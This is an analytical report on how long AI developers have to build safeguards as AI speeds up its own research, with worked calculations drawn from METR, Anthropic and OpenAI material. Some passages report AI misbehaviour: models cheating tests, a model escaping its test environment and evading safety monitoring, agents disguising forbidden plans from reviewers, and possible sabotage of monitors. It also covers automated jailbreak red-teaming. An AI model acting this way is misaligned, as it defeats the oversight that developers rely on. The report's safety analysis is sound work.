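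In the July version of its policy, Anthropic counts its threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling of progress that AI has plausibly done much to cause. The baseline for the doubling is now the fastest progress Anthropic saw sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. An earlier wording used the pace of 2018 to 2024.

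In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably but not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes that public statement and describes a less certain version that Anthropic showed METR privately. The private version's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also that the real figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the threshold by July 15, the date the risk report covers.

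A small METR team also spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, from August to October. It interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of the question, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it did this because the information could speed up other developers.

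According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

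The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

The results translate into windows as follows. Each row starts from a gap that would have taken 12 months at the earlier pace.

| Measurement | Pace compared with before | Window |
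|---|---|---|
| Time horizons, doubling every 4 months instead of 7 | 1.75 times | 6.9 months |
| Reasoning models compared with older models | 2–3 times | 4–6 months |
| Anthropic's index, its own models | 1.9 times (1.5–2.8) | 6.3 months (4.3–8.0) |
| Anthropic's index, all developers' models | 1.4 times | 8.6 months |
| METR's overall judgement of Anthropic | About 2 times (1.3–3) | 6 months (4.0–9.2) |

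The "before" differs from row to row, so the five figures don't measure the same thing. If a developer based its 12-month estimate on the past year's progress, the estimate already includes much of the acceleration, and halving it would count that acceleration twice.

The cause of the acceleration does not affect the length of the current window, but it matters for later windows because acceleration from AI may continue as AI improves. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks other factors probably played a part in late 2025. METR also reports that AI cannot yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

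The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a much smaller speed-up for the year, of 1.15 to 1.3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, believes Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. She points out that the company wrote in its S-1, the filing a US company makes before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

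The best evidence for a slower pace comes from work inside other companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from test scores with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated time horizon is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured and 41 times as long as Google's. These gaps would not imply a slower pace if the extrapolated and measured horizons were growing equally fast, but OpenAI's measured horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. The window may therefore be longer than the table suggests for thresholds that depend on messy, practical work, such as OpenAI's biology threshold, which includes fixing laboratory procedures that go wrong.

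### Feedback and bottlenecks

In the worked example, the rate of progress doubled every year. That could happen through a feedback loop in which better models do more research, which produces even better models. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict that automating AI research could compress many years of progress at the current rate into months. Cotra argues that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

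Davidson (2026), a researcher at the research institute Forethought, breaks the loop into three links in *Updates from METR report*. More capable models provide more research labour, the extra labour increases total research effort, and the extra effort produces more capable models. Davidson asks whether this loop is strong enough to speed up over time without more computing power.

Suppose, for example, that the first window lasts 12 months and each later capability level takes 1.5 times as much research effort to reach as the one before, because the easier discoveries have already been made.

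- Reaching each threshold doubles the total effort: 12, 9, 6.8 and 5.1 months.
- Reaching each threshold doubles only the labour, and a fixed supply of computing power limits the experiments, so total effort rises by √2, or about 1.4: 12, 12.7, 13.5 and 14.3 months.

The windows shrink if effort grows faster than the difficulty of the work. In the second case, the windows get longer even though AI still doubles the available labour at every threshold. Real developers keep buying more chips, which would shorten the windows somewhat.

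The bottleneck objection rests on this difference. Anthropic relied on it in April when it wrote that researchers have to try promising ideas at large scale, which takes computing power however quickly they had the ideas. In the strictest version of the argument, the scarcer input limits the rate of progress, so extra labour achieves almost nothing.

Davidson thinks the METR assessment rules out that version. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled while its computing power grew no faster than before, so labour must have helped. He still finds it plausible that computing power will become a bottleneck later. Some algorithms may also work only in very large training runs, so researchers cannot discover or use them until they have more chips.

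Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the published version, as Mowshowitz points out.

The evidence has made Davidson much more confident that AI research will soon be fully automated, but only moderately more confident that progress will keep accelerating afterwards, which he writes "could go either way". Even without continued acceleration, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast. A 12-month window would then shrink to four to six months, shorter than the nine-month lead time in the example.

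A developer can calculate the window twice, once with AI research at a constant, higher rate and once with the rate still growing. If the safeguard would be late even at the constant rate, the decision to start early does not depend on whether feedback keeps raising the rate.

### When one model uses up the window

All these calculations treat progress as smooth. In practice, the difference in capability between one model and the next can be larger than the gap between two thresholds.

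Suppose the thresholds are at 100 and 112 points, a company's best model scores 98, and scores have been rising by one point a month. The company expects to reach the first threshold in two months and the second 12 months after that. If the model it trains next month scores 113, it passes both at once. The window then lasts only as long as the model takes to climb from 100 to 112 during training, perhaps a few weeks. A safeguard that takes nine months to prepare would be more than eight months late, even though the company estimated the trend correctly.

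A smaller jump can use up most of the window. If the new model scores 108, four points remain, or four months at one point a month. If a model scores J points above the first threshold, the time left is (G − J)/r. A company can use the largest jump it has seen as a cautious value for J.

Anthropic saw a jump of this kind in early 2026. The most capable model in its February risk report was Claude Opus 4.6. On February 24 the company began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally, which improved on Opus 4.6 most in cybersecurity. Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so very reliably, although the test left out some of the browser's defences. It could also find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers by itself.

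Anthropic decided not to release the model generally and gave a limited group of partners access for defensive work. It also planned to develop the safeguards that later general releases would need. The jump in capability therefore came before the company had the safeguards ready for a general release.

The same model scored only slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on some biology tests. On two long virology tasks it scored 0.81 and 0.94, compared with 0.79 and 0.91 for Opus 4.6. A single index of general ability would hide how much the gains differ between fields, so a developer has to estimate J, like G, separately for each kind of threshold.

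A single jump also makes the trend harder to measure. Anthropic compared the slope of its index before and after a chosen model and found that progress had become 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast, depending on which model it chose. A 12-month window would shrink to 6.5 months at the low estimate and 2.8 months at the high one. The newer slope is based on few models, and few existing tests are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely.

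After interviewing the people responsible, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, and argued that the jump was therefore not a sign of AI doubling the pace. It also noted that the measurement covered only past progress and could not show what Mythos Preview would contribute to later models. Neither point gave the company more time to prepare for the model it already had.

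The pace of progress after a jump matters almost as much as the jump's size. In the example, if later models returned to the old trend, scores would not reach 112 until month 14, and the company would have about 13 months after the 108-point model instead of four. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could be read as one step up at Mythos followed by the old rate of progress. But he argues that the newer internal models rule this out, because including them raised Anthropic's estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

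In August, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" as a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks, but a smaller step than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. The company was also less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered increases in ability. A developer in that position might not notice a jump until its staff start using the model.

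## Estimating how far AI can speed up safeguard work

Faster AI research should also help the people who build safeguards. If everything happened twice as fast, a 12-month window would shrink to six months, but a safeguard that normally takes nine months to build would take four and a half and still be ready in time. *AI for AI safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two feedback loops, one in which AI improves capabilities and one in which it improves safety. It recommends putting enough AI labour into safety to outpace or restrain the growth in capabilities.

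The calculation holds only if AI shortens every part of the work on a safeguard, including the wait for builders, suppliers and outside reviewers.

### Splitting the lead time

A developer can divide a safeguard's lead time into a fixed part, which AI cannot shorten, and the rest:

new lead time = fixed part + (remaining part / speed-up)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program will run if they speed up only part of it. The 11-month classifier project from the earlier example could divide as follows, assuming experts need a month to agree on the specification, outside testers need another month, the extension waits on contractors and partner companies, and AI does the other work three times as fast.

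| Step | Months before | Fixed | AI can speed up | Months after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specify | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Research | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Build | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Test | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Extend | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 11 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The new lead time is 5 + 6/3 = 7 months. A tenfold speed-up would reduce it to 5.6 months, and even if AI did its share instantly, it would still be five. Changing the order of the work can also cut the seven months to five, if staff do two months of the extension during the first two steps.

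With a 12-month window, the original classifier would be ready one month early. If AI progress becomes twice as fast, the window falls to six months, and AI has to do its share of the safeguard work six times as fast to finish the classifier in time (5 + 6/6 = 6). If progress becomes more than 2.4 times as fast, the window is shorter than the five-month fixed part, and the classifier will be late however much AI helps. METR's range for Anthropic's current pace, 1.3 to 3 times, includes 2.4.

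This comparison is a little unfair to the optimists, because capabilities research has slow parts too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers have to manage ambiguous goals, and it takes them a long time to learn whether a new algorithm really improved a model. In Cotra's model, which also allows for limited computing power, researchers who work four times as fast make progress only 1.5 times as fast. If the people building the classifier get the same help from AI and computing power does not hold them back, the results are:

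| Speed-up of the work AI helps with | Window (months) | Lead time (months) | Slack (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| 2 times | 9.9 | 8 | 1.9 |
| 4 times | 8 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| 9 times | 6 | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| 16 times | 4.8 | 5.4 | −0.6 |

Moderate help from AI leaves this developer better prepared than no help. The advantage disappears as the speed-up grows, because the five fixed months take up a growing share of the window. It also disappears if safeguard teams gain less from AI than capabilities researchers do. With a fourfold speed-up for research and a twofold speed-up for the classifier, the window and the lead time are both eight months. So the reply can be right for a while, depending on how long the fixed part is and whether AI is as good at safeguard work as at capabilities research.

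### Where AI already works faster

Red-teaming has produced the clearest success. In February 2026, Anthropic set out to build a method of finding jailbreaks that would do at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty combined. It was only moderately confident of succeeding by January 2027, but it announced in October that it had done so.

Anthropic compared the automated system with the bounties it ran against its biological-weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11. The system attacked the same three generations of classifiers with the same eight questions, for a total of 24 question-classifier pairs. It beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and matched it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the bounties.

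Going from two weeks to 48 hours would be a sevenfold speed-up, and going from three months to 24 hours would be about ninetyfold. In the example, AI can speed up one month of testing. Either speed-up would cut that month to a few days at most, and the lead time from 11 months to about 10. The saving is greater when testers find a serious hole, because they can retest the repaired classifier within days instead of a month.

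Anthropic designed this test and judged the result itself. When it announced the result, it planned a longer account but had not yet published how it scored the attacks or how much its staff had helped the system. The comparison covered only biological weapons, although the goal also included chemical ones. Bounty participants choose their own hours, so the weeks and months partly reflect how often they worked. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) gives a better measure of the human effort. It reports more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming on a newer version of the classifiers, close to a year of full-time work for one person.

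AI can speed up the research step too. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes an automated search for probes, which are small detectors that check a model's internal activity for signs of misuse. The search used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly edits the best programs found so far. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve to find more effective prompts for attacking their own safeguards.

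Preventing a model from misbehaving of its own accord takes a different kind of research, with more mixed results. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on how to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. This resembles people supervising an AI more capable than they are. A score of zero meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and a score of one meant it did as well as it possibly could.

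Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and reached 0.23. The nine copies reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics (0.94) and less well on programming (0.47). But when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tested only one idea there and used a simple scoring method, so the failure may be weak evidence about automated research in general. Still, a method found quickly on a small model can't be counted as a safeguard until it also works on production models.

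Later work came closer to practical use. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five AI agents work on reducing ten known alignment failures, including deception and obeying jailbreaks. The agents proposed training methods, tried each on a small model for about 30 minutes, and built on what worked. For seven of the failures, 28 experienced safety researchers also proposed methods, with up to eight hours each. The agents passed the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for each human.

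The comparison favors the agents, because their figure is the best of roughly 150 tries, while the humans had one attempt and could not revise it after seeing results. The agents' methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The best result scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training.

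Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may still improve more slowly than capability. Their agents could try so many ideas because each trial was short, but some failures may appear only when a model works by itself for days. Five machines can finish 150 training runs of 30 minutes each in 15 hours. If every trial took three days, the same machines would need 90 days, and smarter agents would help only by choosing better trials.

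### Finding a flaw and fixing it

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI predicted that models would soon do most security work, including defending against other models, and it expects this to let its safeguards keep up as models improve. The idea has some support. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) presents 16 case studies of AI agents in cybersecurity and argues that agents make it much cheaper and quicker to find out whether a new defence is feasible. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that by October the company had used its strongest models to attack the barriers around its own training and had found weaknesses in those barriers.

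Safeguard work at OpenAI went more slowly that summer than the company had predicted. After the Hugging Face incident, staff had to review the company's research workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had taken substantial engineering work and delayed its research. Many of Astra's training and evaluation jobs were still waiting to move to the more secure systems.

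When AI speeds up one step, the delay can move to later steps. In Project Glasswing, a larger project, Anthropic and about 50 partners use Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. They found more than ten thousand serious ones in roughly the first month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic concluded that progress in software security is now limited by how quickly people can verify, report and repair flaws, and no longer by finding them.

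Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 findings listed as fixed, or 0.8% of the total. Only 9.8% had reached the software's maintainers. Maintainers work for many separate organisations, so an AI company should be able to repair its own systems faster. It would still need someone to confirm that each flaw is real and that the repair does not break anything else.

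### More AI research means more to check

The fixed part of the lead time can also grow when a backlog of work awaits human review. In April, such a backlog led Anthropic to freeze its training environments (the sets of tasks and automatic scores that its models learn from), because production had outpaced review. These environments need review because a faulty one can reward a model for cheating.

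Suppose a company makes 1,000 environments a month, automatic checks flag 100 of them, and its reviewers can handle 120, so there is no backlog. If AI triples production, the checks flag 300 a month and the backlog grows by 180 a month. After three months it is 540 cases, or four and a half months of work for the same reviewers. Making the automatic checks run faster would not help, since the reviewers would have the same number of cases to decide. The company would need more reviewers, fewer false alarms or a slower supply of environments.

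During the freeze, Anthropic chose the last option and required every repaired environment to pass a new certification before going back into training. It has since begun tightening the rules for dismissing a warning, and it expects the teams that build environments to help make the warnings more accurate.

Relaxing the review instead could be dangerous. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing signs of cheating. It later deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have. In cybersecurity simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. Several of the company's public models went through the same simulations, and none behaved as badly.

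### Buildings, suppliers and outside reviewers

AI speeds up physical and institutional work much less, such as making the new chips and vetting the staff that SL5 requires. A secure data centre needs construction crews, inspections and guards, and even ordinary vetting requires checking records and holding interviews. In February 2026, Anthropic listed continuous vetting for people in high-risk jobs among its possible security projects, but the two projects it began in April covered isolated networks and verifying which model produced an output.

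AI can speed up only parts of an outside review, such as reading documents and running tests. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI and the assessors have to agree on the scope, the assessors need a secure place to work on site, and there is a disclosure period before publication. AI doesn't make the two sides agree sooner, and a company that rushed its assessors would get a less independent review.

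These delays matter most for the highest levels of security. Suppose a secure facility takes 36 months, of which 30 are construction, hardware and vetting. If AI does the other six months of work three times as fast, the facility takes 32 months. The same speed-up cuts the time for the classifier from 11 months to seven, but a safety level that requires both still takes 32 months.

### Trusting safeguards that AI builds

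Unlike construction, human review is work that a developer can choose to hand to AI. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) sets a goal of having, by January 1, 2027, a system that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement. By the same date, the company wants AI to search records of all its critical development work for security threats and for worrying behaviour by employees or AI. This would turn some of the fixed part into work that AI can speed up. But the models doing the checking would be closely related to the models they are supposed to restrain.

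A model acting to reduce its restrictions could sabotage safeguard work by leaving a gap in a monitor it was asked to write, or by not reporting a gap it found. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) argues that AI-made safety work could mislead a developer even without any intent to sabotage. The argument concerns questions that have no clear test, such as whether a model that behaves well in an experiment will also behave well in use. People often judge these questions badly, so if developers train a model to produce research that reviewers approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers miss.

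AI can also make mistakes that a human reviewer would not think to look for. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent writes a test for a scheming model and puts the word "scheming" in the file's name, where the model under test can see it. They also cite a less innocent case, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when Anthropic gave it impossible coding tasks.

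More checking by AI may add less assurance than it appears to. Suppose a safeguard has a flaw, and each reviewer has a 30% chance of missing it. If ten reviewers work independently, the chance that they all miss it is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If the ten are copies of one model with the same blind spot, the chance could be as high as 30%. For real copies, the chance would be somewhere in between, and nobody knows where. Bowkis and colleagues raise the same problem for whole bodies of research, where ten papers that share a mistaken assumption can look like ten separate pieces of evidence.

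In their experiment, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the cheating affected the methods that Chen and colleagues reported. However, the agents and the reviewer that confirmed each case were all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, so the 2.4% leaves out any cheating that Opus 4.8 is bad at recognising. The researchers also point out that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

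How much this matters depends on the safeguard. If an automated red-teamer finds a jailbreak, anyone with access can run it to check that it works, so it matters little whether the red-teamer is trustworthy. If it finds nothing, the classifier may be strong, or the red-teamer may be weak or holding back. Anthropic's comparison with its bounties helps because it shows that the system finds at least as much as people do. No similar comparison exists for a monitor that has to catch a model hiding its intentions, because nobody has a collection of real cases to test it on.

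Developers can reduce the risk by having a different model do the checking, keeping some tests where the AI cannot reach them, and having people examine a sample of the work. Chen and colleagues kept one test per failure hidden from their agents, and required the agents to describe each method in writing before seeing its score. These precautions take time, and people have to do part of the work. If they add two months to the fixed part of the example, the classifier takes nine months instead of seven and misses an eight-month window by a month.

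## Choosing when to start

Once a developer has estimated the window and the lead time, it can work out the latest safe date to start on a safeguard by counting back the lead time from the early end of its forecast for when a model will reach the threshold. If a model could plausibly reach the threshold as early as December 1 and the safeguard takes seven months, work has to start by May 1, even if the developer thinks the following March is more likely.

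### Starting before the earlier threshold

In the example where the pace of progress doubles every year, models reach thresholds equally spaced in capability at intervals of 9.1, 5.9 and 4.4 months. Suppose each threshold requires a new classifier, which takes 11 months to build without AI's help and 7 months with it. Month 0 is when a model reaches the threshold at the start of the 9.1-month gap.

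| Window | Classifier needed by | Slack with an 11-month lead time | Start | Slack with a 7-month lead time | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1 months | Month 9.1 | −1.9 months | Month −1.9 | 2.1 months | Month 2.1 |
| 5.9 months | Month 15.1 | −5.1 months | Month 4.1 | −1.1 months | Month 8.1 |
| 4.4 months | Month 19.5 | −6.6 months | Month 8.5 | −2.6 months | Month 12.5 |

With an 11-month lead time, the developer has to start 1.9, 5.1 and 6.6 months before its models reach the earlier threshold of each pair. With a seven-month lead time, it can start 2.1 months after the earlier threshold in the longest window, but has to start 1.1 and 2.6 months before it in the other two. More help from AI would not cut the lead time to fit the 4.4-month window, because the classifier's schedule includes five months of waiting for people and other companies.

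When the lead time is longer than the window, work on one level has to begin before work on the previous level ends. If each classifier takes seven months, two projects overlap for one month and later for two and a half months. If each takes 11 months, two projects are under way nearly all the time, and three overlap for a couple of weeks.

A team that can build only one classifier at a time falls further behind with each level. If each classifier takes seven months and the team finishes one exactly on time in month 9.1, the next is 1.1 months late and the one after that is 3.6 months late. If each takes 11 months, the delays are 5.1 months and more than 11 months. The developer therefore needs enough staff to work on two or three levels at once, and must hire them before the overlap begins.

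Overlapping the work also means designing safeguards for models that nobody has seen. With an 11-month lead time, work on a classifier needed in month 19.5 starts in month 8.5, when the company's models still have to cross two other thresholds before one needs the classifier.

### When the arrival date is uncertain

How early is "the early end of the forecast"? That depends on how much worse it is to be late than early. Suppose finishing a month too early costs E, mainly in staff time that could have gone elsewhere, and finishing a month too late costs L, in added danger or a delayed model. If p is the chance that the threshold arrives before the safeguard, putting off the finish by a month costs about pL and saves about (1 − p)E. The two are equal when:

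p = E / (E + L)

If being a month late is nine times as bad as being a month early, the developer should accept a 10% chance of being late, or a 1% chance if it is 99 times as bad. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but planning for the middle of the forecast makes sense only if being late is no worse than being early.

Suppose a company sees a 10% chance that a model reaches the threshold by month 6, a 50% chance by month 12 and a 90% chance by month 24. For a seven-month safeguard:

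- Planning for month 12 means starting in month 5, with a 50% chance of being late.
- Planning for month 6 means that work should have started a month ago.
- Starting today means finishing in month 7, with about a 17% chance of being late if the probability rises evenly between months 6 and 12.

If the safeguard turns out to take 11 months, starting today leaves about a 43% chance that it will be late. Underestimating the lead time can therefore do as much damage as underestimating the speed of AI progress.

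Forecasts can also change by more than a safeguard's lead time. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Within three months, one of the project's forecasters moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. If a safeguard that takes 11 months to prepare had to be ready by then, its start date would move from about the end of 2028 to the summer of 2027, which was still more than a year away. Work on a secure facility that takes 36 months would have needed to start in mid-2025, months before he changed his forecast.

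The AI Futures Project moved its dates only slightly earlier in its next update, so not every revision is that large. But in *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that there is too little evidence to pin down the date, and that people should plan for the whole range of possible dates with a portfolio of work. For safeguards, that favours starting the 36-month items based on an early date, even though that date may well prove wrong.

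### Three triggers

A company can start work on a fixed date, start when a model reaches a certain score, or keep a permanent team working on the next level. These approaches give the same result only if progress stays steady.

In an example using the earlier thresholds of 100 and 112 points, a model has just scored 100 and scores are rising by one point a month. The company expects to reach 112 in 12 months and needs seven months to prepare the safeguard, so it plans to start in month 5, when it expects a score of 105. But the pace doubles over the year, and a model reaches 112 in month 9.1.

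| Trigger | Work starts | Safeguard ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | Month 5 | Month 12 | 2.9 months late |
| A score of 105 | Month 4.4 | Month 11.4 | 2.3 months late |
| Threshold seven months away at the latest measured pace | Month 3.2 | Month 10.2 | 1.1 months late |
| Continuous work | Month 0 | Month 7 | 2.1 months early |

A calendar date is easy to budget for, and outsiders can check whether the company kept to it. It also works when capability tests are poor. But if progress speeds up, the date stays the same unless someone decides to move it.

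Measured triggers start preparation based on test results from the models themselves. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes evaluations that show when a system is approaching a capability threshold. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which concerns a possible government-led project, recommends requiring staff to report capabilities well below the level that would pause development. It would set the reporting level very conservatively while the science of testing is young.

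Anthropic had a trigger of this kind in its 2024 and 2025 policies. If a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, the company would test it for more advanced research abilities and speed up its preparation of stronger safeguards. It also aimed to have ASL-3 security in place, or nearly so, by then. The third version of the policy, from February 2026, suggests it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds for AI research, with less demanding safeguards.

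The company has to add testing time to the lead time. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed about a month for a full assessment and the decision that followed. In the example, a month of testing would make the safeguard 3.3 months late instead of 2.3. A sudden jump in capability is worse because one model can pass both the trigger and the threshold on the same day.

Continuous work avoids both problems, but it costs more. If the pace had stayed at one point a month, the permanent team would have finished five months before anyone needed the safeguard. It is also easy to move people off such a team to other work, as the delay to Anthropic's study of isolated networks showed. In the third version of its policy, Anthropic says it publishes safety goals partly as a "forcing function" for work that can conflict with immediate commercial priorities. A permanent team probably needs deadlines as well,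 so that managers notice when it falls behind.

A company could combine these methods by working continuously on projects that take years, starting shorter ones when test results reach a set threshold, and setting a calendar date to start those anyway in case the tests miss something.

### Turning a capability margin into months

Developers often measure the distance to a threshold in effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods.

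A margin of this kind lasts for a number of months that depends on the pace of progress. If effective compute grows by a factor of A each year, a k-fold margin lasts:

12 × ln(k) / ln(A) months

At 9-fold yearly growth, a fourfold margin lasts 7.6 months. At double that pace, or 81-fold yearly growth, it lasts 3.8 months. If a safeguard takes seven months to prepare and work starts when the margin begins, it would be ready about two weeks early in the slower case and more than three months late in the faster one.

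| Yearly growth in effective compute | A fourfold margin lasts | Margin needed for 7 months | Margin needed for 11 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 7.6 months | 3.6-fold | 7.5-fold |
| 35-fold | 4.7 months | 8-fold | 26-fold |
| 81-fold | 3.8 months | 13-fold | 56-fold |

When the pace doubles, the developer has to square the margin to keep the same lead time. At the fastest pace in the table, an 11-month lead time requires starting work 56-fold below the threshold, which few companies would think of doing.

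The 35-fold figure was Anthropic's rough estimate for 2018 to 2024. It multiplied 4.2-fold growth in computing power by a 2.8-fold gain from better algorithms and a threefold gain from improvements made after training. Under the same policy, the company fully reassessed a model after a fourfold rise in effective compute or after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out its abilities. If a model was just below a threshold, the company could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase until the ASL-3 safeguards were ready. That option makes the margin safer because the company can slow training rather than rely on the margin lasting.

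Even at today's pace, it is uncertain how long a given margin of effective compute will last. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth in training compute at fivefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates that algorithms become roughly three to four times as efficient each year. Using the threefold figure, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and a fourfold margin lasts 6.1 months. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, gives a much higher estimate for algorithms. At 60-fold, effective compute would grow 300-fold a year and the margin would last 2.9 months. This estimate may overstate progress at the frontier, because it measures how much less compute later models need to match a level that others have already reached.

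The size of the margin is also hard to estimate. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer, but the company later admitted that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish one. Anthropic said its methods could not predict the buffer with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough predictions, and it dropped the requirement in October 2024.

A developer can reduce the problem by setting the trigger in months and recalculating it after each measurement of the pace. In the example with scores, seven months is a seven-point margin at one point a month and a 14-point margin at two. The thresholds are 12 points apart, so at the faster pace work has to begin before scores reach the earlier threshold. In the table of triggers, recalculating cuts the delay from 2.3 months to 1.1. The remaining delay comes from acceleration after work has started, which a developer can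 cover only by forecasting it or adding a reserve.

### The case for waiting

Starting early has drawbacks. The further off a danger is, the less anyone knows about it, which Ord called "nearsightedness" in a 2014 essay on when to work on reducing catastrophic risks. Anthropic has left its later safety levels largely undefined, and it found fixed lists of future controls too rigid.

A company that starts too soon may build the wrong safeguard. It might spend a year on a classifier for one kind of biological misuse and then find that the next model is dangerous mainly because it can attack computer systems. Managers may also be reluctant to abandon a classifier they have already paid for.

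Early work also takes people away from present dangers. If ten engineers spend five months on a safeguard for a later level, that is 50 person-months not spent on the models already in use. Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not cover its contractors for 11 months, and a better design for the next safety level would not have closed that gap. Checking too often can also take time from other work. Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full assessments from three months to six because the shorter interval left teams too little time to improve their methods. But six months is longer than two of the three windows in the worked example, so that interval may be too long on its own.

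Waiting may also make the work easier, because better AI can help with it. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models this trade-off for a company that can pause capability research for 12 months and use the computing power for safety research. Without a pause, the company would take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Gan takes these figures from the AI Futures Project's judgements. The best time to pause depends on whether safety research becomes more productive as models improve, and on how much early safety knowledge still applies to the final model:

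| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies | Best month to pause | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting lowers the risk noticeably only when later research is much more productive and early knowledge loses much of its value, and even then by only three percentage points. The percentages are based on guesses about unmeasured quantities, so the pattern is more useful than the numbers. Gan also points out that a later pause cannot undo danger the company has already accepted. If the company has promised to keep the monthly risk below a limit, it has to pause before its models exceed that limit, even if research would be more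 productive afterwards.

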